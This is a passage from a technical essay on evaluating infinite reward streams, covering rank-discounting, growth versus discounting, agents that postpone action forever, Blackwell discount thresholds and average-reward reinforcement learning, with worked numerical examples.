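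This answer is reasonable if the 100 could have gone to some of the steps that get nothing. It is less convincing if those steps will get nothing whatever we do, because giving 100 to one generation then leaves the others no worse off.

Rank-discounting can also make an agent change its plans. Suppose β is 0.55 and the agent must choose between (3,1,4,5,5,…) and (3,2,2,5,5,…). If we leave out the factor 1−β and the 5s, which are the same in both, the first stream scores 1 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.3025 × 4 = 3.86 and the second scores about 4.01, so the agent plans to follow the second. After it receives the 3, the remaining streams are (1,4,5,5,…) and (2,2,5,5,…), which score 3.2 and 3.1, so it now prefers the first. The preference changes because the 3 had pushed the 4 one place further down the list and reduced its weight. Zuber and Asheim accept that their ranking can cause inconsistency, but find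 that it causes no trouble in two standard models of economic growth.

In a later paper, Asheim and Zuber extend the approach to populations of different sizes and show that it can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Without the factor 1−β, any number of lives at level 1 scores less than 10 when β is 0.9, so a large enough group of excellent lives is always better. If we apply the same rule to the days of one life, it favours the Century of Ecstasy. With ecstatic days worth 1,000 each and drab days worth 1, the century scores almost 10,000 and the Drab Eternity only 10. But adding one drab day to the century makes the life worse by this rule, even though that day is worth living. The score falls to about 9,001 because the new day takes the highest weight and pushes every ecstatic day one place down the list.

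## Growing streams and endless postponement

Most of the theorems so far assume that rewards have a ceiling. Without one, rewards can grow faster than discounting shrinks them. Even with a ceiling, an agent may always gain by waiting one more step.

### When growth outruns discounting

Suppose rewards grow by a factor g at each step, as in (1, g, g², …). Each term of the discounted sum is then γg times the one before. The sum is 1/(1−γg) if γg is below 1, which means the discount rate is higher than the growth rate. Otherwise the sum is infinite.

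| Growth per step | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.97 | γ = 0.98 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 33 | 50 | 100 |
| 1% | 25 | 49 | 98 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 32 | 94 | 2,500 | infinite |
| 5% | 400 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The growing stream (1,2,3,…) has a finite discounted value for every γ below 1 because its percentage growth falls towards zero. For streams that grow unevenly, *Optimality Criteria for Deterministic Discrete Time Infinite Horizon Optimization* (Schochetman and Smith, 2004) gives a test based on the running total. If the running total grows by about 2 per cent a step in the long run, the discounted sum is finite at any discount rate above 2 per cent.

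The problem remains if we read γ as the probability of surviving each step. If rewards grow by 2 per cent a step and have a 1 per cent risk of stopping at each step, the expected reward rises by about 0.98 per cent a step. The expected total is therefore infinite, although the rewards are certain to stop eventually.

Limit discounting needs a finite discounted sum for every γ close to 1, so its formula fails even for streams with slow exponential growth. At 2 per cent growth, the sum becomes infinite once γ reaches about 0.9804. If we kept using the formula where the sum is infinite, a stream that doubles at every step would get 1/(1−2γ), which tends to −1 as γ approaches 1, so it would rank below a stream of zeros. We could count an infinite lead as a win instead, but the limit would no longer measure the size of the lead.

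The long-run average is infinite whenever the rewards eventually stay above any level we name, so it can't separate even (1,2,4,8,…) from (1,2,3,…).

Running totals still rank such streams. A reward that starts at 1 and grows by 2 per cent a step first exceeds a constant reward of 100 at step 234, and its running total is ahead from step 328 on. A discounting agent prefers the constant reward unless γ is above about 0.9802. Above about 0.9804 the growing stream has infinite value, so the agent prefers it on the basis of two finite values only when γ is between these two thresholds.

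### What a delay costs a growing stream

For bounded streams with a long-run average, a payment equal to that average makes up for one step of delay under limit discounting. The growing stream has no finite average, and under running totals no payment is large enough. After T steps, a delayed copy of any stream has collected everything the original has except the reward at step T. That missing reward is always 1 for the constant stream, but it is T for the growing stream. An agent that accepts a payment of 50 for delaying the growing stream therefore falls behind at step 51, and the gap keeps growing. With discounting, a payment of 10 is enough at γ = 0.9, and a payment of 100 is enough at γ = 0.99.

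Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle must count this delay as a loss, even though that may look like a bias towards early rewards. The delayed stream (0,1,2,3,…) contains every reward in the original (1,2,3,…), each one step later, with an extra zero in front. Ord points out that subtracting 1 from every step of the original produces the same stream. The Pareto principle requires us to rank that stream below the original, and its rank can't depend on how we produced it.

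Ord concedes that this violates some interpretations of impartiality over time. It doesn't violate time neutrality, though, because a delay moves infinitely many rewards.

A reward stream records only the size and date of each reward, so anyone who wants to treat the two changes differently needs more information, such as who receives each reward. One reason to treat them differently is that postponing everyone's life by a year need not make anyone's life worse, while taking something from everyone does.

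### The agent that never acts

The reward available can also grow the longer an agent waits. Hutter's agent, from the discussion of changing one's mind, may act once, at any step, and gets (k−1)/k for acting at step k. If it looks only one step ahead, it never acts. An agent that weighs all steps equally and looks at the whole future has a similar problem, because acting one step later always gives a larger reward.

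If this agent knows that it will live for m steps, it should act at step m. If it lives forever, acting at step k+1 instead of step k always adds 1/(k(k+1)) to its reward, so no step is best. As m increases, the best step moves later, and the best plans approach one in which the agent always waits and gets 0. Hutter comments that "immortal agents are lazy".

Comparing running totals gives a ranking for every pair of plans in this example. Never acting ranks equal to acting at step 1, since both pay 0, and below every other plan. There is no best plan for the same reason that there is no largest whole number. The long-run average is less helpful because every plan averages 0, so never acting counts as optimal.

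With a discount factor γ, waiting from step k to step k+1 is worthwhile if γ × k/(k+1) is more than (k−1)/k. This simplifies to k² < 1/(1−γ), so the agent should wait until k is at least 1/√(1−γ).

| γ | Best step | Reward collected | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.547 |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.90 or 0.91 | 0.822 |
| 0.999 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.939 |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.99 | 0.980 |

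As γ approaches 1, the value of the best plan approaches 1, but the best step again gets later without limit. Hutter warns that the limiting plan can perform very poorly, and here it earns no reward. The earlier guarantee for finite Markov decision processes doesn't apply because the reward depends on the date, and recording the date in the state requires infinitely many states.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a version from the philosopher John Pollock. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves for ever, and Pollock asks when we should drink it. *The Doubling Box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a sealed box whose contents double every day until an immortal owner opens it. Opening it a day later is always twice as good, but an owner who never opens it gets nothing.

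### The indefinitely postponed splurge

In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), Koopmans asked how much a society with a steadily growing population should save if it doesn't discount. He found that there is no best plan if everyone counts equally, no matter when they live.

The reason involves the golden rule, the level of capital per head that allows the highest consumption per head a society can maintain forever. Near this level, a little extra capital per head produces just enough to provide each additional person with the same extra amount. People can therefore save a little more now, maintain the extra capital while giving up almost no further consumption, and let some later generation consume it.

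Suppose 100 people each give up one unit of reward, and each person alive when society consumes the resulting capital gains one unit. If the population grows by 2 per cent a year, 200 people gain after 35 years, 400 after 70 years, and more than 100,000 after 350 years. Waiting longer always increases the total gain. In *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, Shiell (2005) explains that in the limit society saves everything and never consumes the extra capital. Koopmans called this the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge.

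If a population grows by 2 per cent a year, weighting each generation by its size has the same effect as weighting all generations equally and applying a discount rate of minus 2 per cent. Koopmans found that zero is the lowest rate at which a best plan exists. A planner who weights generations by size must therefore discount each person's reward by at least 2 per cent a year, so that someone living 35 years from now counts at most half as much as someone living today. Koopmans took this to suggest that an endless future places "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". He added that an endless future alone doesn't cause the problem, since Ramsey had found a solution for a population of constant size.

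Rendall reports in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* that some economists use the paradox to argue for discounting. In *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, Rendall (2018) replies that utilitarians who don't discount could never get trapped in endless saving, whether they succeed in following their theory or merely try to. Rendall is right that the theory never recommends endless saving, because a society that saves for ever makes the sacrifice and gets nothing for it, which is worse than splurging at any date. But the theory doesn't recommend any particular date either, so the planner still has no best plan.

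### Ways to stop waiting

Discounting gives a best date to stop waiting only if waiting longer adds less value than the discount removes. In this table, the wine is worth k at step k.

| Option | Effect of waiting one more step | Best step at γ = 0.9 | Best step at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | adds 1 | 9 or 10 | 99 or 100 |
| Splurge with 2% population growth | multiplies the gain by 1.02 | the first possible | none |
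| Doubling box | multiplies the contents by 2 | none | none |

An agent that discounts gives up time neutrality unless γ represents a real risk. If the bottle has a 1 per cent chance of breaking at each step, even a time-neutral owner should drink the wine at step 99 or 100. If the doubling box had the same chance of being lost at each step, its owner would still have no reason to open it on any particular day.

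A ceiling on rewards doesn't guarantee a best date to stop. Hutter's agent can never get more than 1, and it still has no best date. *The Doubling Box* also considers a box whose value approaches a ceiling of 10. If it is worth 5 on the first day, 7.5 on the second, 8.75 on the third and so on, waiting another day is always better. But because of the ceiling, an owner who stops after ten days loses less than 0.01.

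A ceiling and a discount factor below 1 together guarantee a best date, because only finitely many dates can be worth more than any given positive amount. At γ = 0.9, the owner should open this box on the third day. But as Ord notes, with a ceiling we could no longer say that an extra happy life adds the same value however many others there are.

Another option is to settle for a plan that is good enough. Hutter's agent could act as soon as the reward is within 0.01 of the ceiling, which happens at step 100. But that margin is arbitrary, and a margin of 0.001 would mean waiting until step 1,000. The choice matters more when there is no ceiling, because then no plan is close to the best. If the original doubling box starts with one token and its owner decides that 1,000 is enough, the owner opens it after ten doublings and gets 1,024 tokens, although waiting one more day would have brought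 2,048.

We could also consider only finitely many stationary policies, since a finite set of plans always contains a best one if the criterion can compare them. If Hutter's agent can't tell which step it has reached, its only deterministic policies are to act at once and never to act. Both give a reward of 0, so both are optimal within this set. An agent that can count to 100 does much better by acting at step 100, but the limit on its memory then determines which plan is best, as γ or the margin did before.

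The set of policies must be finite to guarantee that one of them is best. Suppose an agent that can't count acts with probability p at each step. Its expected reward is 1 − p ln(1/p)/(1−p), which is about 0.953 when p is 1 per cent and 0.993 when p is 0.1 per cent. Lowering p raises the expected reward as long as p stays above 0, but at 0 the agent never acts, so none of these infinitely many policies is best.

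Finally, we can accept that some problems have no best plan. This keeps our ranking of streams but drops the rule that an agent should always choose the best option. Whatever Hutter's agent chooses, it could have chosen something better. It can still rule out never acting, because acting at step 2 or later is better. This seems the most honest response when there is no real risk of losing the reward, although the agent's choice of when to act will be partly arbitrary.

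### When an undiscounted best plan exists

Schochetman and Smith look for conditions that guarantee a best plan without discounting, where the planner wants to keep costs low. We can think of one of their examples as improving a machine. The owner pays 1 at each step while improving it. If the owner stops after k steps, running the machine costs 1/(k+1) per step forever, and the owner can't start improving it again.

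One more step of improvement always lowers the total cost eventually, but an owner who never stops improving the machine pays 1 at every step, the same as one who never starts. The owner should improve the machine for 31 steps if it will run for 1,000, and for 999 if it will run for a million. If it will run forever, no plan is best when plans are compared by running totals. Comparing long-run averages doesn't help this time, because the owner can bring the average cost as close to zero as they like but never to zero.

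Schochetman and Smith call a plan efficient if it reaches each state it passes through at the lowest possible cost. Efficient plans exist under mild conditions, for example if there are finitely many possible states at each step. In the machine example, however, only one route leads to each state, so every plan is efficient, including improving the machine for ever.

Efficiency is more useful if the agent can switch between plans. Suppose that from any point on one plan, the agent can join any other plan within some fixed number of steps. Suppose also that the highest possible cost per step shrinks to zero, even if the total is infinite. Then every efficient plan is optimal under the catching-up criterion.

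If an efficient plan x fell behind another plan y by some lasting amount, the agent could follow y for a long time and then switch to x. The switch takes a limited number of steps, and late steps sacrifice almost no reward, so the agent would reach a state on x with more total reward than by following x from the start. This contradicts the efficiency of x, so x cannot fall behind y in this way.

If the costs don't shrink to zero, the result is weaker. Every efficient plan has the lowest possible long-run average cost, as long as the highest cost per step grows more slowly than the number of steps and some plan has a finite average cost. The stronger result also covers growing costs if discounting makes the cost per step shrink to zero over time, even if the discounted total is infinite. Neither result applies to the machine or to Hutter's agent, because stopping and acting are irreversible.

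Koopmans's growth problem has a best plan without discounting if each generation counts equally, whatever its size. Ramsey had measured each plan's shortfall from the highest attainable reward, which he called bliss. Koopmans measured it from the golden rule instead. Suppose the golden rule gives a reward of 10. A plan with rewards 8, 9, 9.5, 9.75 and so on falls short by 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 4 in total. A plan that stays at 9 has an infinite shortfall. Shiell explains that in Koopmans's model, the total shortfall always either converges or grows without limit. Plans whose shortfall grows without limit are infinitely worse than those with a finite total, and the best plan moves steadily towards the golden rule.

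This solution gives each person in a larger generation less weight. Shiell proposes to count everyone equally and rule out any plan in which consumption per head ever falls. That removes any reason to save for a splurge, since consumption would have to fall afterwards, and the best plan again rises towards the golden rule. But Shiell's proposal gives up the Pareto principle, because it forbids a generation from consuming more than the golden rule allows even if this would leave every other generation's consumption unchanged.

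## Choosing an objective for long-horizon decision problems

An agent's designer has to choose one of these criteria before the agent can plan. A small Markov decision process shows how much depends on the choice. The agent makes only one decision, at the first step, and has three options. It can take a reward of 100 and get nothing afterwards, enter a loop that gives a reward of 1 at every step starting now, or get nothing now and enter the same loop one step later.

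| Objective | Take 100 | Enter now | Enter late | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 9 | Take 100 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999 | 100 | 1,000 | 999 | Enter now |
| Long-run average | 0 | 1 | 1 | Enter now or late |
| Limit-discounted | last | first | second, by 1 | Enter now |

The discounting agent switches from the 100 to the loop at γ = 0.99. If the prize is P instead of 100, the switch comes at γ = 1 − 1/P, so an agent with γ = 0.999 still takes a prize of 2,000 over the loop. For any γ chosen in advance, a large enough prize will make the agent turn down the loop, so someone who wants it to always prefer the loop can't use the same γ for every problem.

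### The threshold discount factor

In any one finite problem, the set of optimal policies stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* calls this threshold the Blackwell discount factor. At every γ above it, the discounted-optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. The Blackwell discount factor in the example above is 0.99.

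This threshold can be higher than the point from which a particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal, and the paper finds that earlier work, including Dewanto and Gallagher's, often overlooked the difference. In its example, an agent chooses between three short streams, each followed by zeros:

- A gives 1 at once.
- B gives 0, then 6, then −8.
- C gives 0, then 8/3, then −16/9.

A is worth 1 at every γ. B is worth more than A when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. C is worth less than A except at γ = 3/4, where they are equal. So A is optimal at every γ from 1/2 up, but the threshold is 3/4 because a program that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 may return C, which is not Blackwell optimal.

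The best policy can also switch back and forth as the discount factor γ changes. For any list of discount factors, the paper constructs a problem in which the better of two policies switches at each one. A policy that is best at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 may therefore not be best at γ = 0.999.

To choose a discount factor that is sure to be above the threshold, we need an upper bound on the threshold. The discount factors at which two policies tie are roots of a polynomial, and 1 is also a root. If all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a known common denominator, we can scale the polynomial so that its coefficients are whole numbers of limited size. Any two different roots of such a polynomial are at least a known distance apart, so the last tie below 1 must be at least that far from 1.

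This distance can be extremely small. For the choice between 100 and the loop, which needs only three states, the paper's formula guarantees the right answer when 1/(1−γ) is about 2 × 10²⁶, although the true threshold for 1/(1−γ) is 100. Standard double-precision arithmetic would round the recommended γ to exactly 1.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves the bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. It also replaces γ with an interest rate ρ, where γ = 1/(1+ρ), so the bound depends on how close ρ can be to zero when two policies tie. With n states, the resulting polynomials have degree at most n − 1, compared with 2n − 1 before, and much smaller coefficients. In our example, no coefficient is larger than 1,200. By a classical result of Cauchy, every nonzero root is then at least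 1/1,201 from zero, so any 1/(1−γ) above 1,202 is enough.

Some problems have thresholds for γ extremely close to 1. In a simplified version of an example by Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent at the foot of a ladder can rest for a reward of 0 or start climbing for a reward of −1. At each rung it moves up with probability 1/2 and otherwise falls back to the foot. At the top it receives a reward of 1 per step forever, which eventually outweighs the penalties from any number of failed attempts. But a discounting agent climbs a ladder of 10 rungs only if 1/(1−γ) is at least about 1,034. The minimum exceeds a million for 20 rungs and a billion for 30.

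The bounds also require exact data. If an agent must choose between a single reward of 1 and an endless reward of ε per step, the threshold is 1 − ε, which approaches 1 as ε shrinks. An agent that only estimates its rewards from experience can't rule out a tiny ε, so it can't calculate a safe γ.

When a problem is fully known, a threshold close to 1 doesn't prevent efficient computation. The number of digits needed to write a safe γ grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and linear programming can handle such numbers in polynomial time. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* uses this to find Blackwell-optimal policies in any finite problem with rational data. An older method also takes polynomial time, but it solves a long sequence of linear programs and, according to the paper, has no known public implementation. For games between two opposing players,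 Allamigeon and colleagues describe finding a polynomial-time method as an open question.

### Why reinforcement learning usually discounts

In reinforcement learning, discounting keeps the values finite and makes the standard method of calculating them converge. That method repeatedly updates an estimate of each state's value. Each new estimate is the highest expected value, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If two sets of estimates differ by at most d, they differ by at most γd after one update. Since γ is less than 1, repeated updates converge to the correct values from any starting point.

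For a single state that gives a reward of 1 and returns to itself, each update replaces the value estimate V with 1 + γV. Starting from 0 with γ = 0.9, the estimates are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. Without discounting, they are 1, 2, 3 and so on, growing without limit. Subtracting the average reward at each update doesn't always make the estimates converge. Suppose a process alternates between state X, which gives a reward of 1, and state Y, which gives 0. The undiscounted estimates for (X, Y) are (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. Subtracting the average reward from both leaves their difference unchanged, so the estimated advantage of being in X still alternates between 1 and 0 instead of converging to the correct value, 1/2.

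Dewanto and Gallagher add that discounting reduces the variance of estimates. If each reward in the loop includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the variance of one sampled discounted total is 1/(1−γ²).

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Updates to get within 1% of the loop's value | Variance of one sampled total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 50.3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 | 500.3 |

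When the reward at each step has independent noise of equal variance, an agent that compares discounted reward totals to find out whether an action gives 1 more unit of reward at the first step needs about 95 times as many samples with a discount factor of γ = 0.999 as with γ = 0.9.

More sophisticated methods also slow down as γ rises. According to *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025), the upper bounds on running time for known algorithms that depend on γ grow as a power of 1/(1−γ). The power is 1 for strategy iteration, which improves a policy step by step, and 3 for some methods that learn from samples. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the bound by about 10 for strategy iteration and about 1,000 for those sampling methods.

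These drawbacks are a reason to choose a γ no higher than the problem requires. Dewanto and Gallagher trained agents on a small navigation task where the threshold for γ was about 0.83. Agents with a lower γ learned worse policies, and those with a higher γ learned more slowly. But the threshold changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even among tasks of the same kind, so a γ that works well for one task may work badly for another.

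When data are limited, a γ below the threshold can give better results. Dewanto and Gallagher cite work by Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer on problems where most steps give no reward. Lowering γ makes the objective less accurate, but it can reduce the errors in the estimated values by more than the accuracy it loses.

A low γ can also stop an agent from learning which option pays more. Suppose a familiar machine pays 0.5 per step. An untried machine has a 1 per cent chance of always paying 1 per step and otherwise always pays nothing, and a single try reveals which. Trying it is worthwhile only if 1/(1−γ) is at least 99. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore never tries the new machine, and if that machine is the good one, the agent gets half the possible reward forever. Hutter notes that this can happen at any γ below 1. His date-based weights 1/(k(k+1)) avoid it because the agent's horizon keeps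 growing, and in this example the agent tries the machine at step 196 or 197.

### The case for learning the average directly

If the aim is a high long-run average and γ is only a mathematical aid, one can try to maximise the average directly. Sridhar Mahadevan surveyed methods for this in 1996. Dewanto and Gallagher recommend these methods for processes in which every policy keeps revisiting every state. They argue that every policy with the best average is then also Blackwell optimal, so there is no need to find the right γ.

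Policies with the same average reward can still differ in bias. Suppose state Y pays nothing and leads to state X. In X, an agent can either collect a reward of 1 and move to Y, or collect 0.75 and have an even chance of staying in X or moving to Y. Both policies average 1/2 per step, but the first has a higher discounted value for every discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The difference is small and approaches 1/12 as γ approaches 1. An agent that only maximizes average reward still doesn't need a discount factor.

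Dewanto and Gallagher also point out that researchers usually discount rewards while training an agent but judge it by its undiscounted total reward over a fixed number of steps. That total is closer to the average reward than to the discounted sum, so training an agent on the average matches the evaluation more closely.

Discounting can be especially awkward when steps are very short. Van Roy gives the example of an Internet switch that may take a hundred million actions per second, although its performance matters for years. If γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, γ = 0.999 gives the agent an average lifespan of 1,000 steps, or ten microseconds. Any sensible γ would have to be extremely close to 1, so Van Roy suggests taking the limit as γ approaches 1, which gives the average reward per step.

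In 2019, Abhishek Naik and several colleagues raised a more basic objection to discounting in processes that never end. In a large problem, an agent can't store a separate value and action for every state, so it has to use an approximation. A change that improves its behaviour in one state can then worsen its behaviour in another. There may be no available policy that is best from every state, so the agent needs some way to weigh the states against each other.

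Suppose a machine alternates between states X and Y, and its controller can't tell them apart. Setting A gives a reward of 3 in X and 0 in Y, while setting B gives 1 in X and 1.8 in Y.

| Setting | Value from X, γ = 0.5 | Value from Y, γ = 0.5 | Mean of the two | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.53 | 3.07 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

A is better from state X and B is better from state Y. If we weight the states by how often the machine visits them, A is better overall. But this weighted mean of the discounted values always equals the long-run average reward divided by 1−γ, here 1.5/0.5 for A and 1.4/0.5 for B. Discounting therefore changes only the scale, and the ranking is the same for every γ.

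This is a strong argument against a discount factor that has no meaning of its own. It is weaker when the agent starts in a known state and γ represents a real risk of ending. We can then weight the states according to where the agent starts, and we care about the discounted value from that starting state.

### Permanent mistakes and early rewards

Mistakes may be permanent even in a process that never ends, as in Hutter's example of losing an arm. If an agent can't recover from a bad state, its long-run average reward depends on a few early decisions, and it may have to make those decisions to learn which ones they are. An agent that doesn't know the rewards in our first example could try the 100 to find out, and would then lose the loop permanently. Discounting doesn't make such exploration safe either, though a low γ makes the loss look smaller.

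Permanent mistakes also make the long-run average hard to optimise for the many learning methods that improve a policy through small changes. Suppose the orchard owner fells the trees with probability p at each step. The average is 1 if p is 0, but it is 0 for any higher p because the owner will eventually fell the trees. Lowering p from 10 per cent to 1 per cent therefore doesn't raise the average at all. The discounted value, by contrast, changes smoothly with p at any γ below 1.

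Most recent algorithms for the average therefore assume that such traps don't exist. A common assumption is that the process is unichain, but *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* notes that checking this is NP-hard even for a fully known problem, so no known method does it efficiently in all large cases. Traps are mainly a difficulty for learning, because linear programming can find the policy with the best average in any fully known finite process without this assumption.

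The average also ignores early rewards, so every policy scores 0 in a task that is certain to end. Van Roy breaks such ties in Tetris by comparing the policies' biases, and a policy's bias here equals its total reward.

Dewanto and Gallagher suggest restarting the task whenever it ends, so that the average is no longer 0, but this changes the objective. Suppose one policy earns 10 in 5 steps and another earns 12 in 10 steps, and restarting takes one more step. The first policy averages 10/6, or 1.67, and the second averages 12/11, or 1.09. The first is therefore better for an agent that will repeat the task indefinitely, but an agent that will do it only once earns more with the second.

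### Reaching the average through a chosen γ

Much recent work seeks the best average reward by solving a discounted problem, with γ chosen to suit the process. Hong and Tewari (2025), in *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs*, assume that the best achievable average is the same from every state. They measure a problem's difficulty by its span, the largest difference in bias between two states under an optimal policy. Roughly, this is the total reward an agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best.

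A lemma they use states that the best discounted value, multiplied by 1−γ, is within (1−γ) × span of the best average. Together with the identity behind the last table, this implies that a policy optimal for γ loses at most (1−γ) × span per step. If the span is 10 and we can accept a loss of 0.01 per step, 1/(1−γ) = 1,000 is enough.

An agent can be nearly optimal even when 1/(1−γ) is far below the threshold. Suppose a machine pays 1 per step, and its owner can give up one step's reward to raise the pay to 1.000001 forever. The upgrade is worthwhile only if 1/(1−γ) is above about a million. But the span is only about 1, and an owner with γ = 0.99 who never upgrades loses only a millionth per step.

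The remaining problem is that the agent may not know the span. *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (Zurek and Chen, 2025) studies an agent with a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. With S states, A actions, span H and an acceptable loss of ε per step, the best possible method needs about SAH/ε² simulated steps, apart from constants and logarithms. For 100 states, 10 actions, a span of 10 and a loss of 0.1, that is about a million. Earlier methods had to be given H to achieve this, but Zurek and Chen achieve it without H by using the data to choose the effective horizon.

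*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the approach to agents that plan for the worst case within a range of possible transition probabilities. It gives one algorithm for when the span is known and another for when it is not.

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) studies the simpler plan of estimating the transition probabilities from data and then solving the estimated problem as if it were exact. One way to prove that this works is to choose γ so close to 1 that discounting and averaging nearly agree, both in the true problem and in every problem that might be estimated from the data. But the required 1/(1−γ) can be enormous, and earlier guarantees for discounted problems grew with its logarithm, which blocked the proof. The paper's sharper guarantees make this proof possible.

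Without a simulator, an agent has to learn during a single endless run. Hong and Tewari measure its regret, which is how far its total reward over T steps falls short of what the best long-run average would give. Their method keeps the regret to about span × √(d³T), where d is the number of features that describe each state and action, so the average shortfall per step shrinks as 1/√T. The method searches only the states the agent has visited for the one with the lowest estimated value, so its computation doesn't depend on the total number of states, which may be infinite. A previous method with the same guarantee had to search all the states.

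The assumptions are demanding. Rewards and transition probabilities must be linear in the known features, and the agent must know the span or an upper limit on it. The best achievable average must also be the same from every state, which excludes our first example, where an agent that has taken the 100 can only average 0. These methods make the choice of γ much less arbitrary, but only for problems where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

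### What a reward signal can express

So far we have taken the rewards as given, but not every goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards, discounted or not. In 2019, Silviu Pitis studied which goals can be expressed this way by looking at preferences between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for choices under risk.

Suppose an agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, so that each prospect X has a utility U(X). Suppose also that the first step never changes how the agent ranks what follows. Then putting action a in state s in front of every prospect leaves their ranking unchanged, including the ranking of gambles between them. Two utility scales that rank all gambles the same way can differ only in their unit and zero point, so

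U(a in s, then X) = r(s,a) + γ(s,a) × U(X).

The change of zero point is the reward, and the change of unit is the discount factor. Both can depend on the state and the action. In Pitis's theory, the discount factor γ(s,a) can be above 1 at some steps, as long as later rewards are discounted in the long run. For example, factors that alternate between 1.25 and 0.5 reduce the weight on later rewards by 37.5 per cent every two steps.

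A variable discount factor can account for an orchard owner's ability to reduce the risk of losing the orchard to a storm. Suppose harvesting pays 1 per step, with a 1 per cent risk of losing the orchard at each step. Maintaining a windbreak lowers the pay to 0.8 but cuts the risk to 0.5 per cent. The expected total is 1/0.01 = 100 without the windbreak and 0.8/0.005 = 160 with it, so the owner should maintain it. Using a γ of 0.99 in both cases would value the windbreak option at only 0.8/0.01 = 80, and the owner would wrongly reject it. Setting γ to 0.99 without the windbreak and 0.995 with it gives the correct totals.

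In 2023, Michael Bowling and three colleagues identified the extra condition that preferences must meet, besides those of expected utility, for rewards with a given discount factor γ to express them. If γ is 1 at some step, the agent must find two coin flips equally good: one between "this step, then A" and "B", and one between "this step, then B" and "A". This is because the step adds the same reward whichever future follows it. If γ is 0.9, the condition is the same except that the option beginning with the step must have probability 1/1.9, or about 53 per cent, in both gambles.

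Some reasonable goals fail these conditions. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total earnings. With nothing earned so far, it prefers a guaranteed 4 to an even chance of 0 or 10. After earning 100, it prefers the gamble, so its past earnings affect how it ranks future rewards. We can fix this by including past earnings in the state and defining each reward as the increase in the square root of total earnings. The goal then fits the formula, but the process has many more states.

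The long-run average fits the formula only trivially. Adding a first step never changes the average, so r would have to be 0 and γ 1 at every step, and the rewards could not show which policy is better. Undiscounted totals do not fit the formula, because the loop would need a utility equal to itself plus 1. Objectives for endless undiscounted streams therefore need a different foundation, such as the axioms that Jonsson uses for the limit-discounted criterion.

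### Matching the objective to the problem

If the end time is known, the agent can simply maximise its total reward. The best action then usually depends on how much time is left, so the state has to include the time remaining. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which is a good idea only in the last few seconds.

A discount factor can still be useful when finishing sooner is better. Van Roy describes a language model that earns a reward only when it completes a correct solution to a mathematical problem. Without discounting, a correct solution of 2,000 tokens (small pieces of text) earns the same reward as one of 1,000. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to favour shorter solutions. In its example, once the discount factor γ is above a threshold, the optimal policy is the one that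 gives the shortest solutions among the most accurate policies.

With γ below such a threshold, an agent would sacrifice accuracy for speed. Suppose one policy is always right after 1,000 tokens and another is right half the time after 200. At γ = 0.999 per token, the policies are worth 0.37 and 0.41 respectively, so the agent prefers the faster one. At γ = 0.9999, they are worth 0.90 and 0.49, so it prefers the more accurate one.

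When the process may end at any time, the discount factor γ should be the probability that the process continues for another step, and it should vary with the agent's actions if they affect that probability. Raising γ towards 1 would be a mistake here, since the agent would then plan for rewards it probably won't receive.

If the process runs indefinitely and the agent can recover from its mistakes, the long-run average is usually the best starting point. It suits Van Roy's queues and switches, where a bad first minute hardly matters over several years. Using the bias to break ties between policies with the same average takes early rewards into account. When the agent also has to learn how the process works, solving a discounted problem with γ based on the span is a practical way to approach the best average.

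The average reward alone is too crude an objective when early decisions are permanent or early rewards matter. For a finite process with known probabilities, one can maximise the average first and then the bias, which gives the limit-discounted choice without having to choose a discount factor γ. If the agent has to discover for itself which steps are irreversible, none of these objectives makes that safe, and it needs outside information, such as a simulator or a list of actions to avoid.

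A decision process with finitely many states and actions has bounded rewards, so it can't model rewards that grow without limit. If rewards do grow this way but the process has a real risk of ending, the expected total is finite when that risk reduces expected rewards faster than growth increases them. Otherwise, comparing running totals may still rank the plans, but there may be no best plan and no threshold for the discount factor γ above which the same plan stays optimal.

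Even without growth, an infinite set of actions can cause trouble. In one of Van Roy's examples, the agent can choose any whole number a at each step and receives a reward of 1 − 1/a. Every policy that ignores the time step averages less than 1. Choosing 1, then 2, then 3 and so on achieves an average of 1, the highest possible. Choosing 2, then 3, then 4 and so on has the same average but gives a larger reward at every step, and starting from a higher number is always better.
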